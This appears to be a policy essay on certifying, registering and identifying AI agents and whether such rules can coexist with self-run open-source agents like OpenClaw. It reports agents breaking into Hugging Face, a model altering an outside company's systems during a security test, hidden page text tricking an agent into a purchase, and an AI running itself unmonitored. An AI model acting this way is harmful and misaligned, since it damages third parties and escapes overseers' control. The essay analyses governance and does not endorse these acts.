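# Whether rules for certified AI agents can coexist with open-source agents that individuals control

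## What certified agents and self-run agents are

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Technology companies run such agents for their customers. Governments and companies have begun to propose rules under which an agent or its provider would need a certificate, an entry in an official list, or a signal that lets others identify it. A self-run agent is one whose software, and usually whose model, runs under an individual's control, with no company able to change or stop it. People can build one by combining open agent software with an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Whether certified and self-run agents can coexist depends a good deal on which part of an agent a rule covers.

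### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts: a model, agent software, accounts and a computer. The model takes a text request and a list of available tools and produces a text reply, which may name a tool and the inputs for it. The agent software carries out what the reply names, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending a message, then feeds the result back to the model as new text and repeats the process. The accounts are the logins, payment details and access keys that let the agent use anything beyond its own machine. The computer is wherever the agent software runs. A model alone can produce the sentence "buy the blue one", but making the purchase also requires the software and the accounts.

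Control over these parts differs between three common arrangements.

| Part | Hosted agent | Open agent software calling a hosted model | Fully self-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the company | the company that supplies the model | the user |
| Agent software | the company | the user | the user |
| Accounts | the user, and the services that issued them | the user, and the services that issued them | the user, and the services that issued them |
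| Computer | usually the company | the user | the user |

The company that runs a hosted agent can rewrite its instructions overnight, block a kind of purchase for every customer, keep logs and comply with a court order. Who controls the program matters more than where it runs. Claude Cowork, for example, installs as a desktop app, but Anthropic chose its default restrictions. The Information reports that by default it runs in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and asks permission before editing files. A user of open agent software can delete the code that imposes similar restrictions.

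In the middle arrangement, the agent software still has to send the task to the model company as text, and the company can refuse the request or close the account. The company has no control over the software on the user's machine, and the user can switch that software to another supplier. In the fully self-run arrangement, no model company handles the task.

The accounts row is the same in all three columns. A shop can close a customer's account whoever runs the customer's agent.

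### OpenClaw

The best-known open agent software is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot and renamed it twice in January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms with OpenClaw as its case study, records its growth to 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) within four days and more than 360,000 by late April. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog, describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that sums up its aim as "Your agent, your machine, your rules", now looks after the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy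 and change it.

The program runs in the background on the user's computer, and the user writes to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app. The March 2026 version that Li and colleagues examined ran commands with the full privileges of the user's login and had no default limit on the number of steps. It could hold risky commands for the user's approval, but the user could also permanently approve a whole type of action. Its "personality" and memory were stored in plain text files that the user could edit. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, brought stronger sandboxing (walling the agent off from the rest of the machine), role-based permissions and better audit records, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026).

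OpenClaw fits both of the right-hand columns of the table. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) explains that a new installation can use a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a paid access key, or a model on the user's own machine. Some company products also use OpenClaw. The Foundation lists Microsoft Scout, a line of workplace agents with their own identity and company-grade controls, as built on OpenClaw technology. It also lists NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with open models so that a person can run everything on private hardware. Meta's assistant Muse shares OpenClaw's design but not its code. *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that Meta wrote Muse from scratch and acknowledged that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it. A rule that targets OpenClaw as a piece of software would therefore apply to Microsoft's managed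 agents as well as hobbyists' agents, but not to Muse.

The number of OpenClaw users is hard to establish. Li and colleagues, relying on outside trackers, give more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running instances for April 2026. The instance figure is doubtful as a total because they report about the same number reachable from the open internet, and OpenClaw's default settings don't allow that access. In July 2026 the Foundation announced 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining a claw. On NPM, a service people use to install such programs, The Information found more than 400,000 downloads in a single day, close to the record of 500,000. At that rate there would be roughly 3 million downloads a week, but these include updates and automated installations, so they don't show how many people use OpenClaw.

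Franzen says public interest peaked in March 2026 and is well down since. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 16,832 changes to the core code in May and 7,124 in June. It also reports that ClawHub, the public registry of "skills" (written instructions that direct an agent to use tools for some task), had 33,399 listings in late March, 65,175 in late June and 68,096 in mid-July. The registry grew by about 130 listings a day between the last two counts, down from about 350 a day between the first two. But a large group of people still maintains the software. Version 2.0, which came out after the study period, had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and contained about half of all the code contributions ever merged into the project.

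None of these figures separates people who run a local model from people who rent one. The closest measurement is of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports that daily internet scans over the year to February 2026 found 152,137 addresses where an Ollama server responded to outside requests. This count is a poor guide to how many people run agents at home, because the scans miss home computers behind ordinary routers, one server can appear under several addresses, and a model server is not by itself an agent. It does show that self-hosted models are used well beyond a few laboratories.

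### The home user

A home user might run OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer. The Information notes that some people buy a separate machine for the agent to keep it away from their other devices. When the home user wants a new kettle, they send the agent a message with a budget.

The home user lets the agent attach to the browser already open on the computer instead of opening a separate one. That browser is signed in to a shop where the home user has an address and a card on file. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the person turns on remote debugging, a feature that lets another program control the browser, keeps the browser running, and approves a prompt when OpenClaw connects. The agent can then use the open tabs and existing logins. It takes a snapshot of the page as text, the model picks an element, and the software clicks or types. The documentation rates this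 method as riskier than using a separate browser, because the agent acts inside the person's signed-in session, and advises it only when the person is at the computer to approve the connection.

The shop receives page requests from a known customer's browser, with that customer's login and home internet address. It may suspect software from the speed or pattern of the clicks, but the agent has shown no credential and nobody has required one. The bank receives an ordinary card payment. No company in this chain runs the agent, and the home user has arguably only let a program press the buttons.

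### Certification, registration and identity marks

Proposals for governing agents often treat certification, registration and identity marks as the same thing. Certification is a finding by an authorised body that an agent or its provider meets set standards. Registration is the entry of an agent or its provider in an official list, with or without a test of quality. An identity mark is any signal that shows that an agent is an AI, which agent it is, or who is responsible for it. For cars, the equivalents are the roadworthiness test, the vehicle register and the number plate. A car with an accurate number plate can still fail its roadworthiness test.

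With agents, it is also hard to say what the certificate or mark applies to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four candidates: the model, meaning the weights, which stay the same until somebody retrains them; the agent as configured, with its instructions, tools and logins, all of which can change from one task to the next; the particular process running on a particular machine; and delegated authority, meaning what a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do on their behalf. A finding about the home user's model would still hold after an edit to the agent's personality file, but a finding about the configured agent might be out of date within hours.

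Organisations also lend agents human logins, as the home user does. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials issued to people.

### Key pairs, signatures and certificates

Most of the proposed identity marks rely on techniques much older than AI agents. These techniques start with a key pair, which is essentially two large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anybody. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, but cannot use the key to produce a new signature.

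The RSA signature scheme, published in the 1970s, can be shown with small numbers, such as a public key of (33, 3) and a private key of 7. To sign the message 4, the owner raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 on the way, the check fails because it still gives 4. Anyone can work out the private key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of about 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to factor those.

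A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed a message, but not who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder. It is a statement that a given public key belongs to, say, a certain bank, signed by a third party whose own public key the checker already trusts. Web browsers come with a list of such third parties and use it every time they open a secure page. This kind of certificate can be confused with the certification of an agent, which is a judgement about the agent's quality or safety.

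A credential extends the idea to other claims, such as whose authority an agent has. It is a digitally signed statement that the agent can show as proof. For example, a bank might sign a credential saying that the holder of a particular key may spend up to £50 on a particular customer's behalf until Friday. The relying party, which is the website or other service deciding whether to admit the agent, checks the bank's signature and the date. It then sends the agent a random number, which the agent signs to prove that it has the private key and not just a copy of the credential.

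None of this requires a company to run the agent. The home user's computer can generate a key pair in a moment, and a bank could sign a credential for it. It is harder for the bank to sign a statement about the software, because the home user can rewrite that software an hour later. The usual proposal for solving this problem is remote attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a report about which software the device is running. Even then, Otsuka and colleagues point out that proof of what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

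### What a rule can govern, and what would count as coexistence

A rule can apply to publishing an agent, running it, or using it to reach a service. Publishing means putting weights or code where others can download them. The publishers are fairly few and easy to find: model developers, the OpenClaw Foundation and the sites that host the files. A home user runs the agent in a private house, on hardware they already own, and no outsider needs to know. When the agent tries to use a service such as a shop, the shop can set terms, require a credential or refuse access. A state or an industry could therefore enforce rules through hosting sites, shops and payment networks, but running the agent at home involves no such intermediary. If a government banned running unregistered agents but left publishing unregulated, it might never learn who complied.

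Both sides draw lessons from the "crypto wars", a dispute, mainly in the United States in the 1990s, over whether private citizens could have encryption that the state could not read. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption software and promoted the Clipper chip, which used key escrow, a system in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that the state can obtain it. Programmers sued, arguing that publishing code is a form of speech. By 2000 the government had abandoned the chip and loosened most of the export rules. Defenders of self-run agents cite that outcome as evidence that states cannot hold back software that people can copy. Supporters of certification can reply that export rules kept encryption weak in mass-market products for years, and that certificates introduced in the same decade came to secure the web without any ban on sites that lacked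 them. They can also dispute the comparison, since encryption mostly protects its user's own messages while an agent acts on other people's systems.

"Coexistence" needs a definition because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it has been achieved. It requires that self-run agents stay legal, that they stay useful in practice, and that the certification rules achieve their purpose even though some agents fall outside them. For a home user, a self-run agent is useful if shops, banks and other services still let it do a fair share of what a hosted agent can do.

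An arrangement can pass any two of these and fail the third. If the law permits the home user's agent but every large shop requires a credential that only companies can get, the agent is legal but nearly useless. If the agent keeps buying kettles through the home user's browser, it is legal and useful, but a scheme meant to make every agent traceable has failed. A scheme with a narrower purpose, such as letting shops know which company will pay when a hosted agent orders the wrong thing, might be unaffected. If the purpose is to prevent grave harm, whether the scheme still works depends on what open-weight models can do, and a handful of agents outside the rules could be enough to defeat it.

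## The case for certifying every agent

Supporters of universal rules argue that agents can harm people who had no say in running them. A home user's agent might fail to pay a supplier or break into a company's systems, and the victims may have no way to find out whose agent it was. Supporters conclude that somebody must answer for every agent, including those that individuals run for themselves. They also argue that if the rules exempted self-run agents, wrongdoers would avoid the rules by running their own.

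### Someone to sue

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, has developed this argument over several years. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) observed that workers must show identification to get a job, and companies must register a name, an address and a person who can be served with a lawsuit. An AI agent needs none of this to start trading. Hadfield asked "who are you going to sue?" if an agent sells faulty goods or steals a deposit.

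The natural person to hold liable for harm an agent causes is whoever set it going, but the victim may not be able to identify that person. Even when the person can be traced, tracing them may cost more than the claim is worth, so people bring fewer claims and the threat of a lawsuit deters less. Hadfield also doubts that courts would hold the person liable for everything the agent did. The law mostly holds people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and nobody can reliably foresee what a machine-learning system will do.

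Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that agents have public, durable and traceable identification, modelled on company registration. A customer can sue a company without tracing its shareholders because a public register gives the company's name and an address for legal papers. Legislators would decide separately who pays. They could make the user, or the developer of the underlying model, strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. They could also make the agent itself a legal person that can sue and be sued, in which case it would need assets or insurance to meet claims. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, who also proposes a registration framework, argues in *Agents, Inc* that contract, tort and agency law cannot work unless someone can identify the responsible party, trace what caused the harm and, where money or serious risk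 is involved, find funds to settle the dispute.

This argument is weaker for the errands many people now give their agents. When the home user's agent buys a kettle, the shop already has a name, an address and a card number. Hadfield accepts that the agents on sale in mid-2025 left the user to enter these details, and is concerned with agents that work for days without supervision. Hadfield's example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who proposed testing whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. A supplier might deal with it for weeks without learning who was behind it.

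### Why the rule would have to cover everyone

A register is of little use if agents can ignore it, so Hadfield proposes requiring anyone who transacts with an agent to verify its registration. Similar rules already penalize employers who fail to check that a new worker may legally work, and banks that open an account for an unregistered business. The state would not need to find each unregistered agent, because shops, suppliers and banks would refuse to deal with it. If the state revoked an agent's registration, the agent would lose most of its economic value at once, even if the program kept running.

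No company can switch off a self-run agent, so it matters that a registration rule would apply to shops. A home user could keep an unregistered agent, but shops would have to turn it away.

Hadfield also argues that private registers would not be enough. A payment network can set rules for its own members, but if an agent harms a business outside the network, that business has no contract with anyone in it. In Hadfield's view, only a public register can govern relations with such third parties and connect the many private schemes.

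The duty to check has two gaps, however. A shop can verify an agent only if it knows that it is dealing with one, and it may not know when the agent works inside the home user's own browser session. The victim of a break-in never agreed to deal with the agent and so had no chance to ask for its registration. A register protects that victim only indirectly, if the businesses that the agent relied on made their own checks. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, suggest stricter checks on agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. In 2026, agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu expect harder cases, such as an attacker who covers the trail or an AI that runs itself on poorly monitored machines with no human behind it, and they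 write that "parties harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse".

In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary on registering large AI models, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly largely conceded the objection that attackers will not register. They expected most compliance to come from people who meant no harm. But they argued that a minimal duty to register would still help, because it would expose the companies and individuals who were motivated to evade it and so deserved a closer look from the police.

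That reply is probably the best argument against exempting self-run agents. If everyone has to register, failing to do so is itself an offence and a reason to investigate. With an exemption, an unregistered agent may belong to a hobbyist or a fraudster, and an investigator can't tell which from the lack of registration. But the argument only works if most harmless people comply. If most OpenClaw users never bothered to register, the police would have a long list of suspects and little reason to pick one over another.

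### From a register to a certificate

The argument so far supports registration, which the home user could manage. They would enter their name, receive an identifier and run the agent as before. Hadfield expects the law to go further. Once a register exists, legislators could set rules on what agents may do and how developers must have trained them, and revoke the registration of agents that fall short. Registration would then have become certification, which is harder for the home user. They may have changed the agent's instructions that same day, and no company takes responsibility for the result.

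Someone would also have to do the testing. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" for AI developers. A government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than it already is without AI. It would license private firms to turn that outcome into technical requirements and tests, and each developer would choose one of these firms as its regulator. Britain's roadworthiness test is somewhat similar, since private garages carry out the inspections under state authorisation.

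Hadfield acknowledges that AI has no established science for measuring a system's risks or reliably reducing them, and that "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, is largely improvised. Certifying an agent is therefore harder than testing a car's brakes, so the case for a register is currently stronger than the case for a certificate. Certification would probably also favour companies over home users, because a company can spread the cost of one assessment across millions of customers, while a home user has only a single, frequently edited agent.

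Even a register of agents has to define what it lists, which is difficult because software can run in several places at once, or vanish and reappear. In 2024 Hadfield called this a thorny question but said law could settle it, as it does for companies by giving each one a unique name and requiring a formal procedure to dissolve it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu now say that a scheme must track how agents descend from one another as people copy, split and merge them, and must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

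Their article describes a design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026. An agent, or in practice its operator, registers with a third-party registry and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops can't combine their records. The identifier hides the operator's name, but the registry can trace it to a legally responsible person. A separate profile lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, the agent's provider, the person it acts for and the limits of its authority. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due legal process. This resembles key escrow, except that the third party holds a name and some records instead of a key to private messages.

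Checking would be optional. A shop could ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile when the stakes were higher, much as people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. Hadfield and colleagues say this could begin with existing technical standards and without new legislation. People could easily run their own agents under such a scheme, but it would lose much of what made Hadfield's compulsory version effective, because revoking a registration would affect an agent only where someone chose to check.

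### What governments have adopted or proposed

The main official schemes differ in legal force and in whom they bind.

| Scheme | Status | Whom it binds | Effect on a home user's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Law | Mainly providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Must disclose that it is an AI in some cases; no registration |
| Chinese registration of algorithms and chatbots | Law | Providers of services to the public | None for purely private use |
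| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Nobody; it advises organisations | None |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, United States | Bill | Federal bodies and, indirectly, their contractors | None at home |
| Estonia's agent code | Bill | Nobody has to register | The user could register one agent |

None of them would require every agent to have a certificate, or even an entry in a register.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of disclosure. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other duties, but not from Article 50.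 It also exempts individuals from the duties it places on users if their use is purely personal. It is unclear who the provider of an OpenClaw agent would be. It could be the Foundation that publishes the code, or the home user who assembled the agent, since the Act also covers systems that people put into service for their own use. Either way, the duty is narrow. An agent that writes to a private seller may have to disclose that it is an AI, but not whose it is. The duty may not apply to an agent that clicks through a shop's web pages, because such an agent is not obviously interacting with a person.

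China already has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. These rules would cover a company that offers agents to Chinese consumers, but not someone who runs an open-weight model solely for their own use.

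Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, writes that it requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of whose authority it acted under, but voluntary guidance can only recommend this. The recommendation reflects a broad expert view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The same document still treats the infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents as a research priority.

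#### The Stop Rogue AI Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). He compares agents to cars, which need a licence plate and insurance so that a person hit by one can find out who is responsible.

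The bill would do much less than that. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would cover verifying what agents do, testing their security and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. Civilian federal agencies would apply the standards in their security programmes, and the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The standards would be voluntary for most other organisations. Kroehl notes that NIST already launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

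The bill is about agents inside an organisation's own network. Its sponsors worry that employees or outside vendors introduce agents without the organisation knowing. An employer might detect OpenClaw on an office laptop and cut it off, but the employee could still use it at home. Senator Mark Warner's separate bill, the AI AGENT Act, concerns independent bodies that would vet companies selling agents.

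#### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to an official identifier for individual agents. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced the plan in June. The identities would cover agents acting for people, companies and organisations, and would let users limit what an agent could do. A user might allow an agent to view data but not change it, to prepare a document, or to draw up payments only within a set limit. People would then not have to give an assistant all their rights, services and data at once. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it must be clear who acts on whose behalf, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

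Estonians already have state-backed digital identities and established ways to authorise someone else to act for them. In *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of Estonia's plan for AI agents, Luukas Ilves (2026) describes the plan as a modest extension of both to agents. Ilves rejects the idea, suggested by some news coverage, that Estonia was about to give machines legal rights.

The draft law that followed was narrower than the announcement. It would let a person register an additional code, linked to them in a shared register, which the authorities could use to check whom an agent was acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the first version let individuals and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. The government then limited this to one agent per individual, with a review before any expansion.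 Registration appears to be optional, since no account of the draft mentions a duty to register. Because the code belongs to a person rather than a product, it could presumably cover a self-run agent as easily as a hosted one.

Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of criticism of the draft, calling it incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. The company warned that the draft could be dangerous in its current form and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and only the State Chancellery did. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registration does not by itself make an agent secure. An agent would have to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as people do with Estonia's ID card or its mobile equivalents. Ansper warned that people could lower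 the security of the whole system by giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection.

Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This corrects the impression left by the June announcement of "digital identities", but it doesn't answer Ansper. A code is just a number unless the agent can prove, normally with a private key, that it is entitled to use it. If a thief can copy the code, the register will attribute the thief's agent to an innocent person, which is worse than attributing it to no one.

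*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November 2026, as an amendment to the Public Information Act. It still needs parliament's approval to become law. According to the Estonian business paper Delovye Vedomosti (2026), the bill's stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. An optional code can serve the first aim for people who choose to use it, but it can't guarantee the second, especially for agents whose users have something to hide.

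### Extending the rules to open-weight models

All these schemes depend on the agent software showing a mark, or on somebody reporting that the agent exists. A person who controls the software can delete the mark. Some people therefore want rules to apply earlier, to the model. Since 2023, Hadfield has advocated a register for the most advanced models, separate from the one for agents. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training data, testing and known risks. They would not have to pass any test, but commercial buyers would have to check that the model was registered, and the government could halt its deployment by suspending the registration.

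Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply when a business downloads an open-weight model for internal use, and notes that open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models anyway. That point is less reassuring now, because Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the skill measured.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls for more than disclosure. The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review of advanced models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this exclusion makes no sense, because a model's dangers don't depend on whether its developer later publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems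 during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test Muse Spark 1.2 less strictly.

MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but wants the government to ban any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment. The government would enforce this ban by acting against sites such as Hugging Face that host the weights and cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them. People could still publish and run models that had passed.

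Critics object that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, sometimes within minutes, so testing the original shows little about the version an attacker would use. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. The comparison is weak because a company can close an abuser's account or repair its model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. Testing the model as an attacker would alter it answers the objection better, and Bengio and colleagues recommend such tests before release. But these tests make the standard much harder to meet. If assessors assume that every removable safeguard will be removed, a very capable open-weight model may fail simply because it is capable, which brings the policy closer to the general ban that MacCarthy rejects.

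MacCarthy answers the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban by noting that governments ban guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect compliance. A ban would push dangerous models into criminal parts of the internet, where ordinary companies would not go to get them. MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China to deal with hosts and cloud providers beyond the reach of American law. This is plausible for the largest models, which need more computing power than most homes have, but less so for a smaller model that thousands of people have already saved. The ban also would not make agents traceable, since someone could build an anonymous agent from a model that had passed every test.

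MacCarthy reports that some officials in the Trump administration suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. The chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the idea. MacCarthy thinks this partly explains why the safety review leaves out open-weight models, including American ones. Because such limits would depend on a model's origin rather than its test results, they could block a Chinese model that had passed MacCarthy's assessment while allowing an American one that had failed it.

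## The case for requiring certification only for access

A narrower rule would leave people free to run any agent they like, but would let a relying party, such as a bank or shop, demand a credential before an agent does something with serious consequences. Hadfield's compulsory register would also rely on banks and shops, but the law would require them to turn away every unregistered agent. Under the narrower rule, the home user's agent could compare kettles, sort files and draft letters without a credential, and would need one only when a service asked for it.

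### Why the service would do the checking

Alan Chan, who researches AI governance, has set out much of the reasoning with several groups of co-authors. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that people who deal with an AI system often cannot find out whether it has passed a safety test, whom to investigate after an accident, or whom to contact to shut it down when it malfunctions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of a system, even a single chat session, an ID with information attached for those who deal with it. They compare this with aviation, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to facts about others of its type. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

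*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, extends the idea. Training each agent to behave well does not settle how agents from different makers will deal with one another and with people. For that, Chan, Wei and colleagues want shared systems outside the agents, much as websites rely on HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. One such system would tie an agent to a legal person, another would give agents channels separate from human traffic, and a third would reverse an agent's harmful actions.

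Because these systems are outside the agent, a bank can refuse a transfer even if the home user has changed OpenClaw's code. The access rule also limits the burden of certification to the few actions that matter most to others.

Like Hadfield's register, requiring certification only for access does little for the victim of a break-in, who never gets the chance to ask for a credential. Harm can also build up from actions too small to trigger a check. For example, a fraudster's agent might send ten thousand messages to strangers, none of which would count as a high-stakes action by itself.

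### Buying a kettle with a credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan also co-authored, describes what such a credential could contain. An agent that borrows the home user's login can do everything the home user can, and the user can withdraw permission only by cutting the agent off from the session. South, Marro and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let a person sign in to one site with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. Their scheme uses three tokens, which are digitally signed statements. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do.

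Suppose the home user wants a kettle, and the shop requires a credential at checkout. They sign in to an identity provider, perhaps their bank, and receive a token that confirms who they are. The agent software generates a key pair. The user sets the limits: this shop, one kettle, up to $50, delivery to the address on file, until Friday. South, Marro and colleagues propose that people state such limits in ordinary language and that software translate them into precise rules. The rules need to be precise because a computer can reliably enforce "up to $50" but not "nothing extravagant".

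The home user signs the delegation token, which lists these limits and refers to the other two tokens. A company that hosts agents could vouch for its agent in the agent's own token. A home user without such a company would have to issue that token themselves, so the shop would learn little from it except which key the agent uses. The shop can instead rely on the home user's identity.

The agent browses without presenting its tokens. At checkout it presents them, and the shop checks the identity provider's signature, the home user's signature and the expiry date. The shop also sends a random number for the agent to sign, then compares the order with the limits. If the limit is $50, the shop accepts an order for a $42 kettle but rejects one for a $60 kettle, even if hidden text on a product page has tricked the agent into ordering it. The tokens cannot prove that the agent will choose sensibly,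 but the shop enforces the limit independently of the agent, so a confused agent can waste at most $50 there.

The token's spending limit has to be tied to a specific shop. If the token only allowed purchases up to $50, the agent could spend $50 at each of ten shops, because no shop would know about the purchases at the others. To cap spending across all shops, someone who sees every payment, most likely the bank, would have to keep a running total.

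The shop then logs the token's serial number, the item, the price and the time. If the agent also signs the order, the shop can later show that the order came from the holder of the agent's key. The shop can't falsely claim that the agent ordered six kettles, because it has no signature on such an order.

On Thursday the home user finds an old kettle in a cupboard and revokes the agent's authority. The identity provider adds the token to a list of revoked ones, and shops that consult the list refuse it. A shop that downloads the list once a day might accept the token for up to 24 hours more. A shop that checks with the identity provider at every purchase avoids this delay, but the provider then learns where the agent shops. Revocation also doesn't undo earlier purchases, so if the agent bought the new kettle on Wednesday, the home user has to return it like any other customer.

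A self-run agent could complete all these steps. It could also skip them by clicking through the shop's pages in the user's browser, as it does now. A credential scheme therefore needs either a way to block agents that skip the steps or a reward for those that identify themselves.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed rewarding providers that register their agents by giving those agents a legal right to use the largest online platforms. He published a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to the U.S. Senate record of the introduced bill, Warner was its only sponsor and it went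 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

Despite that timing, the bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. Warner wants to stop a company like Amazon from admitting only its own shopping agent. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to Warner's 2019 ACCESS Act, a proposal to open social media platforms to outside services, and to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, in which the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network. The commission later set up a register of approved equipment that could connect directly, which is a precedent for registration. The comparison is imperfect because the home user can change an agent every evening, while a telephone stayed the same after approval.

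The draft's central provision is a right of delegation. A user of a large online platform could appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to manage their purchases, posts, other online interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it gave its own agent a connection to the platform, it would have to offer rival agents a functionally equivalent one. An agent would never have more access than its user.

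A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The definition covers shops, social media, messaging, personal finance and AI services. An American home user would gain a right to send an agent to the biggest online retailers, but not to a local kitchen shop or to most banks. Smaller services could still admit or refuse agents as they liked, and the registration duty would not apply there.

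### Registering one's own agent

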